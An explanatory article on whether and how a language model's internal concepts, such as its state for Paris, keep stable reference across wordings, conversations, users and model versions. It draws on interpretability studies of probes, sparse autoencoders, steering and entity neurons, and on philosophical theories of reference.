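# How a Language Model's Internal Concepts Keep Stable Reference Across Contexts and Users

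## What it means for an internal concept to refer, and to keep referring

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies one piece at a time by running such a network repeatedly. The network computes long lists of numbers as it runs, and researchers have found patterns in them that seem to stand for particular things, such as a city, a person or a chemical. An *internal concept* is a learned pattern of this kind, or a combination of such patterns, that a model uses in dealing with one thing, kind or property. An internal concept *refers* if it is about something in the world, roughly as the name "Paris" is about a city.

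"Paris" names both the capital of France and a town in Texas. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) counts telling the two apart among the abilities that make a model's language seem directed at the world. Suppose one of the model's internal states corresponds to the French city. What makes that state about the city rather than the word "Paris" or capitals in general? And does it stay about the city when someone else raises the subject in other words, forty messages into another conversation, or after the developer has replaced the model? Answering these questions requires ideas from computer science and the philosophy of language.

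### From text to activations

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which include whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and first replaces every token with a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The worked example in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers per token; larger models use longer lists. The embedding doesn't depend on the neighbouring text, so "Paris" starts out as the same numbers in a guide to the Louvre and in a Texas weather report, apart from an extra term that some models add to mark a token's position.

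The neighbours come in over the following *layers*, the network's successive stages of processing. On the picture in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), each token has its own running list of numbers, and every component of a layer computes something from the lists and adds its result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token at layer $\ell$ as, in slightly simplified notation,

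$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The list $h_\ell$ is the token's *activation* at that layer. The feed-forward term depends only on the token's own list. Other tokens influence the activation through the attention term. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this term as a weighted sum over the lists at the token's own position and all earlier positions, with weights that the model computes afresh for each text.

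A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so if the preceding text is the same, a model's activations over "Paris" are the same in "Paris, Texas" and "Paris, France". They first differ at the tokens for "Texas" and "France". In "the Texas town of Paris", the activations over "Paris" can reflect "Texas" because it comes earlier. Anyone who claims to have found a model's internal state for a city therefore has to specify the token and layer they examined.

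After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

All these steps combine activations with large tables of numbers, the *weights*. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusting them to make that token more probable in that context. After releasing a model, developers usually keep its weights fixed until the next version, but the model computes new activations for every text.

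Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights, but each conversation has its own *context*, which is all the text the model is processing, including the developer's instructions and earlier turns. When a chatbot appears to remember a customer, the service has usually pasted stored notes into the context. If two people's contexts are identical, the model's activations are identical too, apart from rounding differences between machines.

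### Directions, features and the tools that find them

An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A *direction* is a line in that space along which position tracks some property. If $a$ is the activation and $v$ is a list of numbers that gives the direction, the position is $a \cdot v$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Only 768 directions in this space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now expect models to use these additional directions, representing properties as nearly perpendicular directions spread over many neurons. This is usually called superposition.

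Researchers also often talk of *features*, a notion that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls "central yet elusive". It is elusive partly because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the word has two meanings. Sometimes a feature is a component of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes it is a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity causes problems for questions of reference, because calling a direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" already assigns it a referent. It is safer to use the word only for the component. A feature is then a direction that an analysis tool picks out as standing for one thing or property, and whether it does stand for that thing remains to be shown.

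A *probe* is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to read a property off activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote yes/no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They paired each question with both answers and recorded the activations at the "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between two classes, to separate right answers from wrong ones on 90 per cent of the questions, and kept the rest for testing. A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a property in the texts tested, but it cannot show that the model uses the information, or that the property is the one the analyst had in mind rather than a closely related one.

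A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, $a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are directions and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. The analyst then names a feature by looking at the texts for which its $f_i$ is large. The method can find candidates that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot show that its dictionary is the right way to divide up the model. Williams and colleagues discuss the best-known symptom of this problem, feature splitting, in which the same model yields fewer, coarser features or more, finer ones depending on the experimenter's settings. They suspect that no single correct division exists. If they are right, the question "what does the model's Paris state refer to?" wrongly presupposes a single such state, because there may be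 several equally good candidates.

*Steering* means changing activations along a direction, $a' = a + \alpha v$, and observing the output. This can test whether position along the direction affects the model's output, but it isn't enough alone to establish what the direction stands for. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same change can have very different effects at different points in one conversation.

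The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, says how findings of these kinds might add up to something. On this proposal a system's internal state represents a feature (in the property sense) if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Information" has its technical sense here. The mutual information of two variables is

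$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ measures how unpredictable $X$ is and $H(X \mid Y)$ how unpredictable it remains once $Y$ is given. Information alone comes far too cheap. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the printing works, yet only the streets have anything to do with how a traveller uses the map, so the map represents only the streets. A good probe speaks to the first condition, and one needs interventions such as steering to get at the others. Even a state that passes on all four may represent a feature of text and not a feature of the world. Yetman is neutral on that point, and it is the point on which reference turns.

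### Words, speakers and states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between representations and objects or properties. Names are the standard example, but the entry allows that concepts, mental maps and pictures can also refer. In a conversation with a model, the word "Paris" in the output might refer to something, and so might the producer of the word by using it. A state inside the model might also refer to something, even if the model outputs no word for it.

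Even among people, what a speaker refers to can differ from what the speaker's words refer to. Keith Donnellan imagined someone at a party asking who the man drinking the martini is, when the man they mean has water in his glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul Kripke argued that this man is only the speaker's referent, and that what the words themselves refer to, if anything, depends on convention.

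In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider whether a model's words refer, leaving aside whether the model itself refers as a speaker. Their example is Luke, a student who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence, which credits Peano with Gödel's proof. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. It refers to him because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man. A model trained on the same sentence might inherit the reference in the same way, though Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that it does.

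Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that words can have meaning this independently of speakers' intentions. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and naturally takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will still judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settles which "bat" she used, even against the interpretation any sensible listener would choose. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing settles what its "bat" means. This is a serious argument for ambiguous words. It is weaker for a name with one famous bearer, where they rely on a broader premise, that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible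 languages and only speakers' attitudes select one. Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that a minimal intention would be enough, merely to use the word as one's community does. They leave open whether a model can have even that.

A model's words could refer even if nothing inside the model does. A photocopier can print the word "Paris", which refers to the city, but no part of the photocopier stands for Paris. Rhee similarly objects that appeals to inherited reference connect a model's words to earlier human uses without explaining what internal organisation lets that inheritance guide the model's behaviour. Conversely, a model's state might track a city even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that its sentences mean nothing, just as a compass needle tracks north although nobody means anything by its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that a model's internal states can refer,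 find it plausible that different kinds of representation connect to the world by different means. They set aside whether models understand language or perform linguistic acts.

### Same state, same thing?

The distinction that loose talk of features blurs has a standard form in philosophy. The *vehicle* is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The *referent* is the thing, kind or property in the world that the state is about. Either can change while the other stays, as in these imagined cases:

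| Vehicle | Referent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Paris" in one chat and "the French capital" in another both put activations far along one direction, and both concern the city in France. |
| Same | Different | One direction marks "the person now typing" in every chat, and each chat has a different person typing. |
| Different | Same | Two versions of a model have unrelated directions for the city in France. |
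| Different | Different | A model has one direction for the bat that flies and another for the bat that hits a ball. |

A model's internal concept for the user should refer to whoever is currently typing, so its referent should change from user to user, whereas its concept for Paris should refer to the same city in every context. The concept for the user should work like the word "I". On David Kaplan's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, "I" follows a constant rule of referring to the speaker, and its referent therefore varies with the context.

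The row with different vehicles and one referent has some simple algebra behind it. Ferrando and colleagues consider a toy network $f(x) = xW_1W_2$, whose internal state is $xW_1$. Rotate that state by a matrix $O$ and undo the rotation in the next step, and the result is $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$, which is the same function. The numbers inside can all be different while every output is unchanged, and it would be strange to say that the rotation had altered what the state was about. (Real networks are less free than this, because each neuron in a feed-forward step applies a nonlinear function to its own number, which ties the computation to particular axes.)

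So a changed vehicle is poor evidence of a changed referent. It is more tempting to make the opposite mistake of taking the same vehicle as proof of the same referent. Lampinen and colleagues found a "factuality" direction using contexts that contained only a question and its answer. They then added a short exchange in which the user declares it opposite day and the model answers two questions wrongly. On new questions, the false answers now scored as more factual along that direction than the true ones, though the weights and the direction had not changed. The direction may have stood for truth and then come to stand for something else. Or it may always have stood for something like "the answer that is called for here", which coincides with truth unless the context calls for false answers. Lampinen and colleagues thought the second reading plausible enough to refit their probe with opposite-day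 examples included. Observing the direction at work in both settings can't distinguish the two readings, because it would be present on both.

The same caution applies when comparing models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different architectures can arrange their internal states in similar geometrical patterns without being sensitive to the same property of the input. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is an extreme version of this, in which people just like us use the word "water" for a liquid with a different chemical make-up.

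### Four kinds of change

Reference is stable or unstable under some particular change, and for a model in use there are four worth separating.

Different wordings can refer to the same subject, as "Paris", "the French capital" and "Parigi" do. The model's weights are fixed across these wordings but the tokens differ, so one can ask whether the activations still converge on a common state.

As a conversation gets longer, each new activation can draw on all of the context so far, and a direction that separated true answers from false ones at the start may no longer do so thirty messages later.

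Reference can also change with the user, because two people can mean different things by the same text. Suppose two people each type "Boris likes to party", one thinking of a former British prime minister and the other of a friend. If nothing else in their contexts differs, the model's activations are identical, so no internal state can correspond to the prime minister for the first user and to the friend for the second. Similarly, a user in London who types "There is something in the boot" may mean the trunk of a car, while a user in Toronto may mean a piece of footwear. A user reaches the model only through the context, so the model can track such differences only to the extent that the context contains some trace of them.

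Finally, the model or the world can change. Changing the model's weights changes its activation space, and an old direction may have no counterpart in the new one. Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same unchanged model can learn different features. If the world changes instead, a state for "the president" may work exactly as before even though someone else now holds the office.

Before testing whether a concept's reference is stable, researchers have to find the internal state and then decide what fixes its referent, because the same measurement can count as stability on one theory and as change on another. Suppose a user maintains throughout a long conversation that Paris is a colony on Mars, while the activations keep falling along the direction previously associated with the French city. If a concept refers to whatever best fits the information associated with it, the referent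 may have shifted or disappeared. If it refers to whatever its chain of past uses leads back to, the referent is still the city in France. If it refers to whatever training selected the state to carry information about, researchers can't tell whether the referent has changed until they know what that was.

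## Finding one internal state behind many names and sentences

To find a model's internal concept for Paris, researchers usually work in four steps:

1. Collect many sentences that mention the city under different names, along with sentences that mention other things.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record the activation at the mention, at a chosen layer.
3. Check that the activations group by thing, so that mentions of the French city lie close together however people word them, and apart from mentions of anything else.
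4. Steer or remove the state that these mentions have in common, and see whether the output changes as it should if the model uses that state in dealing with Paris.

The last step matters because mentions of Paris would group together in the same way even if their activations were similar only as a by-product of some other computation.

A name often takes up several tokens, so researchers also have to choose which token's activation to examine. Most use the last token of the name, where the activation can contain information from the whole name.

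### One name for several things, several names for one thing

The grouping check is difficult because names and things don't match one to one. "Paris" names both a city in France and a town in Texas, and the French city is also called "Parigi", "the French capital" and "the City of Light". In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measure both problems. They call it *ambiguity* when different things share a name, and *variability* when one thing has several names.

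Their measure of ambiguity is the entropy of the things a name can stand for,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the name's occurrences that go to thing $i$. In their data "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the Ohio River 12 times, which gives about 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" means the city 26 times, the university 13 times, a town in Mississippi 6 times and a parliamentary constituency 6 times, which gives about 1.20. The measure depends on how often each meaning comes up. If 99 in every 100 mentions of "Paris" were of the French city, "Paris" would score only 0.06, although a model that got the hundredth mention wrong would still have the wrong town.

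To measure how much a thing's names vary, they count the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, divide by the length of the longer name, and average over all pairs of names. Turning "Paris" into "Parigi" takes 2 changes, and the longer name has 6 characters, so the pair scores 0.33. "Paris" and "the French capital" score 0.89, from 16 changes and 18 characters.

A system that relied only on spelling would treat two towns called Paris as the same place and fail to connect "Paris" with "the French capital". A test that includes only one of these problems can therefore make a model look better than it is.

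### "Paris" through the layers

The sentences "She drove to Paris from Lyon" and "She drove to Paris from Dallas" are the same up to and including "Paris". The words that indicate which Paris is meant come after the name, so the activations at "Paris" are identical at every layer.

Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model each sentence twice in a row and recording the activation at the second mention. By then "Dallas" has occurred, so attention can bring information from it to the second "Paris". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the same process for the word "bank". Its embedding might favour the financial institution, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" occur earlier, attention adds information from those tokens and the activation shifts towards the riverbank. Over successive layers, the activations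 for the two versions of "Paris" can move further apart.

"Georgia" names both a country and an American state. Sakata and colleagues plotted mentions of the name in Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Mentions of the country and the state were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separated by layer 8.

### Scoring the groups

A plot can't cover thousands of names, so Sakata and colleagues used a clustering score. To illustrate the score with invented numbers, suppose each activation is a single number. Six mentions of the French city, some worded "Paris" and some "the French capital", have activations 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Four mentions of the Texan town have activations 2, 3, 8 and 9.

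The French mentions average 1.5 and the Texan ones 5.5. If we assign each mention to the nearer average, all six French mentions go to the French average, but so do the Texan mentions at 2 and 3, perhaps because their sentences contain little that points to Texas. The French cluster then has eight members and the Texan cluster has two.

*Purity* measures how unmixed the clusters are. The commonest thing accounts for 6 of the 8 members of the French cluster and both members of the Texan one, so purity is $(6+2)/10 = 0.8$. *Inverse purity* measures how much of each thing's mentions landed in its own cluster. That is all of the French mentions and half of the Texan ones. The formula weights these shares by the number of mentions each place has, which gives $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.8$. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

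$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 + 0.8} = 0.8.$$

This imaginary model scores 0.8 even though it mistakes half of the Texan mentions for French ones. The score stays high because only four of the ten mentions refer to the Texan town. A high average can hide poor performance on the less famous bearer of a name.

The real data came from ZELDA, a collection of sentences that pairs each mention with the *entity* (the particular named thing) it refers to. After dropping entities with fewer than five mentions, Sakata and colleagues had 7,877 entities in 164,516 sentences, including 602 ambiguous names. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all small by 2026 standards.

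They also had to shrink the activations to 20 dimensions first. In thousands of dimensions even random numbers score almost perfectly, because each point lies nearest to the average it helped to make. They chose the 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the labelled groups. A high score therefore has the same limitation as a successful probe, and it doesn't show that the activations at that layer are organized mainly by entity.

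They plotted F1 against difficulty and used the area under the curve as a summary score, where 1 would be perfect. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 as ambiguity varied and between 0.66 and 0.8 as variability varied, well above word embeddings that ignore context. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from data grouped by name and the second from data grouped by entity. In Llama 2 7B, the ambiguity score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and the variability score rose from 0.3 to 0.81. The variability score was lower at layers 16 and 32 than at layer 8, possibly because later layers have more to do with predicting the next word than with identifying the last one.

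All the models did noticeably worse on names that look nothing alike. For example, Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on the Basque basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also gone by "Taugrés". The spellings don't link the two names, so a model has to connect them using the surrounding sentence or associations learned in training.

There is some evidence that the grouping affects output. Sakata and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "[X] was founded in", substituting different names for the same organisation. When an organisation's names were similar to one another, the most common answer made up 71 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 39 per cent when the names were very different. But the comparison covers only 20 organisations of each kind, and an unusual name may also be a rare one that the model has learned little about.

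In a more direct test, researchers replaced Llama 2 13B's activation at "X" with one recorded at a mention of one of two entities, such as San Diego and San Francisco, and asked the model which one "X" referred to. When the activation came from an early layer, the model answered correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the activation carries information the model can use to tell entities apart. But how cleanly an entity's mentions clustered was a poor guide to how often the model answered correctly, with a correlation of only about 0.18.

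The method also can't detect that a model confuses two things unless the data includes both. If a model treats Barack and Michelle Obama alike but the sentences mention only Barack, the score for Barack will still be excellent.

### Getting the name back out

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the activation at the last token of a name and fed it back into the same model in place of an input embedding. Next to it they put one extra list of numbers, which they trained to make the model write out the name that the activation came from. They did not change the model's weights. If the model wrote "Eiffel tower", the activation at "tower" must have contained enough information to recover the whole name.

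The best models recovered up to 65 per cent of names exactly, with the highest rates from middle-layer activations. To check that this wasn't just a general ability to recover the last few tokens, Morand and colleagues trained the same method on random three-token sequences, and it recovered only 9 per cent of them. When the model could also see the original sentence, it recovered 93 per cent of names but only 19 per cent of random sequences. The model can usually copy a name from earlier in the text, so it evidently doesn't need to store all of it in the name's last token.

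Morand and colleagues sorted the names by length and by how often they occur in the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found that frequency affected recovery more than length did. "France" is a single token, while "Mandelbrot" is four, and the method has to recover all four from the activation at the last one, "t". For names common in training, the activation at the last token was enough to recover the name almost as if it were a single vocabulary item. Less common names were harder to recover. If the same holds for other measures of stability, a model's state for the French capital should be more stable than its state for the town in Texas.

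The 65 per cent is an imperfect measure of reference because the score depends on exact wording. If the model produces "New York City" from an activation recorded at "NYC", that counts as a failure, even though both names refer to the same city.

Another of their results does separate the name from the thing named, because the activation that best preserved the name wasn't the one that best preserved facts about the thing. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover, but made it harder to predict the activation for a landmark's country from the activation for the landmark. A linear map could do this with 74 per cent accuracy from the last token alone.

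Morand and colleagues also used the method to follow the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" through Phi-2, a model with 32 layers. At "Lights", the recovered name was "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11, "City of Lights" again at layer 21, and "Paris" at layers 26 and 32. At "landmark", the recovered name at the last layer was "Eiffel Tower". This is one chosen example, and the return to "City of Lights" at layer 21 is a reason not to assume that the model moves steadily from the words to the thing they refer to.

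Grouping was best about a fifth of the way up the layers and name recovery was best in the middle, while in this example the familiar name appeared only near the top. These results don't identify a single layer where a model keeps its state for Paris.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

These studies began with a list of things and looked for the matching states. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had instead started with the states and asked what each one stood for. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token.

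The strongest activations of one well-known feature were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that the feature was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder itself was trained on text. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was also active on "the colored bridge in SF", which describes the bridge without naming it. These results are strong evidence about variability, one of the two difficulties.

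Templeton and colleagues wanted to show two things about such a feature. One was *specificity*, meaning that when the feature is active, the text is about the bridge at least in part. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand of the feature's activations against its description. The strong activations all fitted the description. Weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other tourist attractions and other monuments.

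The researchers also used steering to test whether the feature influenced behaviour. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables, instead of saying that it had no physical form. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* let the public try a version with the feature turned up, whose replies kept coming back to the bridge.

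*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to naming features after their strongest examples, because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. One suggestion in the comments was to ignore activations below about half the maximum.

How much the feature's weak activations on other bridges count against it standing for the Golden Gate Bridge depends on what activation strength means. Beckmann and Queloz propose that for a particular thing, which can't be present to a greater or lesser degree, strength reflects how relevant the text makes that thing to predicting what comes next. A mention of another suspension bridge makes the Golden Gate Bridge slightly more relevant, so on this reading the weak activations are compatible with the feature standing for the Golden Gate Bridge. But we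 would expect the same pattern if the feature stood for something like "famous bridge, especially the one in San Francisco", so differences in activation strength can't show which of the two it stands for.

The steering result also doesn't show that the model depends on the state when it answers an ordinary question about the bridge, which a test of use needs to show. Ten times the maximum is far outside anything the model would compute in normal use, so the experiment shows only how the direction can affect the output at that strength.

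### Suppressing and activating a single neuron

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test. They looked at single neurons in the feed-forward steps. Each neuron computes one number from a token's activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the activation. They call a neuron an *entity cell* if it does this for one particular entity.

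To find candidates, they wrote prompts that vary everything but the entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled each neuron's values by its behaviour on 399 unrelated prompts and ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where $z$ is the rescaled value. A neuron gets a high score if its value is far from normal on every prompt about the entity. They did this for 200 well-known people and places in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of the entities.

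In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the value of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123. Its score on Donald Trump barely moved, from 1.0 to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, a similar intervention substantially lowered the score for the neuron's own entity without causing a general breakdown of the model.

For the reverse test, they replaced the entity's name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at X to the average over all entities, and then turned on one entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 per cent of questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they used the average alone or turned on another entity's neuron. If a neuron held only the spelling "Barack Obama", turning it on could hardly have led the model to his wife's name in a sentence that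 doesn't mention him.

This is the best evidence so far that a model uses a compact state for a particular thing, but several choices make the result look cleaner than it might otherwise. The 63.3 per cent figure covers only the 109 of 262 questions that the model could already answer when given the name. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which they acknowledge can be optimistic. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples the neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, which could push the model away from the right answers even if the neuron normally mattered little. The causal evidence was weaker in the other models, so most models may not use single neurons for most things.

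### One state across languages

Sakata and colleagues tested only English and left open whether the groups would hold across languages. Yona and colleagues repeated their search with different forms of three names. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and results were similarly stable for different acronym forms of "FBI" and for "Paris" written in different languages. Three names aren't many, but similar spelling can't explain every match, since "Paris" in another script may share no characters with the English word.

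*Before the Word* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Dumas and colleagues, who moved activations between translation prompts and argued from the results that a model's state for a concept can be separated from its choice of output language. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature, found by Tarng and colleagues in 2025, that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in the text face ":)", and on code that draws an eye.

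However, a feature may be shared across many languages without standing for any particular thing. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picked out features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer to a problem. The most consistently shared ones marked full stops and colons before the answer, words such as "is" that introduce it, and the start of a reasoning step. This is partly because the features were taken from the token just before the answer, where one would expect features of this kind. Even so, sharing across languages has to be combined with the other tests, and a count of shared features is a poor guide to how many of them stand for cities or people.

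### Does unifying the mentions amount to having a concept?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that it does, at least in an important sense. They start from the widely held view in epistemology that to understand something is to grasp connections. The most basic connection is between different appearances of the same thing, and concepts let people make it. For example, someone with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can connect a photograph, a name and a description of it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this "same-tracking".

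Beckmann and Queloz then argue that training leads a model to develop something that does the same job. Many of the same facts help predict the text that follows "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the Golden Gate Bridge". A model that connects both phrases to one state can apply what it learned from one phrase when predicting the text after the other, so it makes fewer errors. They conclude that the model has a functional analogue of a concept if this state is active on many kinds of references to the bridge, reaches its strongest activations only on those references, and affects the output.

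Beckmann and Queloz consider the sceptical objection that any system that compresses data well will contain variables that correlate with things in the world, and that correlation falls short of being *about* them. They answer that the feature does more than correlate, because steering shows that the model acts on it. Steering leaves open, however, whether the feature is about the bridge or only about what people write about the bridge. They also discuss whether a model can misapply a feature, which depends on what training selected the feature to do.

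The argument has a consequence for reference that they partly spell out. A model won't learn to tell two things apart if doing so never improves its prediction of the next token. Suppose the training text contains the same three sentences about each of two villages with the same name. The model would then have one state for both villages. Training groups together whatever is useful to treat as one thing when predicting text, and this is usually, but not always, a single thing in the world.

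### How the tools mislead

The features an autoencoder finds can differ from the model's states in at least three ways. So far we have mostly treated the two as the same.

One feature can cover several things, which is called *polysemanticity*. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show in a simplified model why an autoencoder would merge things that often occur together. If Paris and the Eiffel Tower always come up in the same texts, and the autoencoder may use only one active feature per text, it has to leave one out unless a single feature covers both. That merged feature lets it reproduce the activation exactly, so merging improves its score on the training objective, although it makes Paris harder to find. Forcing each feature to stand for one thing makes the reconstruction worse or requires more active features. The proof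 relies on assumptions that real activations don't meet, such as exactly perpendicular directions, but the incentive to merge should be much the same.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much overlap remains in practice. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38 per cent of the listed units appeared on all four lists when the units were the model's own neurons, compared with about 18 per cent when they were features from a 16,000-feature autoencoder. A larger autoencoder reduced the overlap further. Parts of speech are much broader than cities, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a feature doesn't necessarily stand for one thing just because an autoencoder produced it.

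**One thing can be split across several features.** *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each feature in a standard autoencoder as active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. On a flat map of activations, mentions of Paris might sit in the middle of a ring of mentions of other European capitals. No single straight line could separate the Paris mentions from all the others, but three lines could enclose them in a triangle. Paris would then correspond to three features being active together, each of which is also active on part of the ring. Examined individually, each would seem to be a muddled feature for European capitals.

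Adding features doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of features can pick out exactly the mentions in a set only if no other mention lies inside the smallest convex region containing the set, which is roughly the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. In the example, Paris meets this condition but the set of other European capitals doesn't, because a band around their ring also encloses Paris.

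**A general feature can fail to be active on special cases.** This is called *absorption*, and it can arise from the training objective that Templeton and colleagues used, which adds a penalty proportional to the total strength of the active features to the reconstruction error. Suppose the activation at "Paris" is $c + p$, where $c$ is a direction for capital cities, $p$ is a direction for Paris, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. The autoencoder could use a feature for each, at a total strength of $1 + 1 = 2$. Or it could use a single Paris feature that points along $c + p$, leaving the capital-city feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but the total strength is only the length of $c + p$, which is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

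Training favours a Paris feature that includes being a capital, so the "capital city" feature activates on Ottawa and Nairobi but not on Paris. An analyst might conclude that the model doesn't treat Paris as a capital, when the gap is only in the feature dictionary.

These errors also affect the test of use. If three features together represent Paris, removing one may change little, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Removing a feature that merges Paris with the Eiffel Tower can damage the model's handling of both. Fereidouni and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how a concept is removed. When they switched the relevant units off completely, autoencoder features gave a more precise result than the model's own neurons in 19 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would produce. When they instead weakened each activation in proportion to how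 likely it was to come from the target concept, the features were more precise in 38 of 40.

Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a feature looks polysemantic depends on the vocabulary people bring to it. Newspapers use "Paris" for the French government as well as the city, as in "Paris has rejected the treaty," so a model trained on newspapers may have learned to use one feature for both. That feature might seem to mix two things to someone who uses a separate word for each.

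## The descriptive account: reference by fit

Suppose researchers found a state that a model uses whenever Paris comes up, however people word it. When the state is active, the model tends to write about the Louvre, the Seine and the French government, and only one place has all of those. On the *descriptive account* of reference, the state is about the French city because the city best fits this information. Philosophers developed the account for names long before language models existed, so most arguments about it concern human speakers.

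### From one description to many

On the descriptive account, a speaker who uses a name has some description in mind, and the name refers to the one thing that fits it. If nothing fits, or several things do, the name doesn't refer. Russell thought that when we ask whether Homer existed, "Homer" is short for a description such as "the author of the Iliad and the Odyssey" (quoted in Sider, *Kripke against Descriptivism*). The account goes back to Russell and Gottlob Frege, although Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, finds it unclear whether either held exactly the view later credited to them.

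The descriptive account explains how an identity statement can be informative. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. If a name's meaning were only the object it names, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would tell us no more than "Venus is Venus", yet people needed astronomy to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The discovery makes sense if "Hesperus" is associated with "the bright star visible in the evening" and "Phosphorus" with "the bright star visible in the morning".

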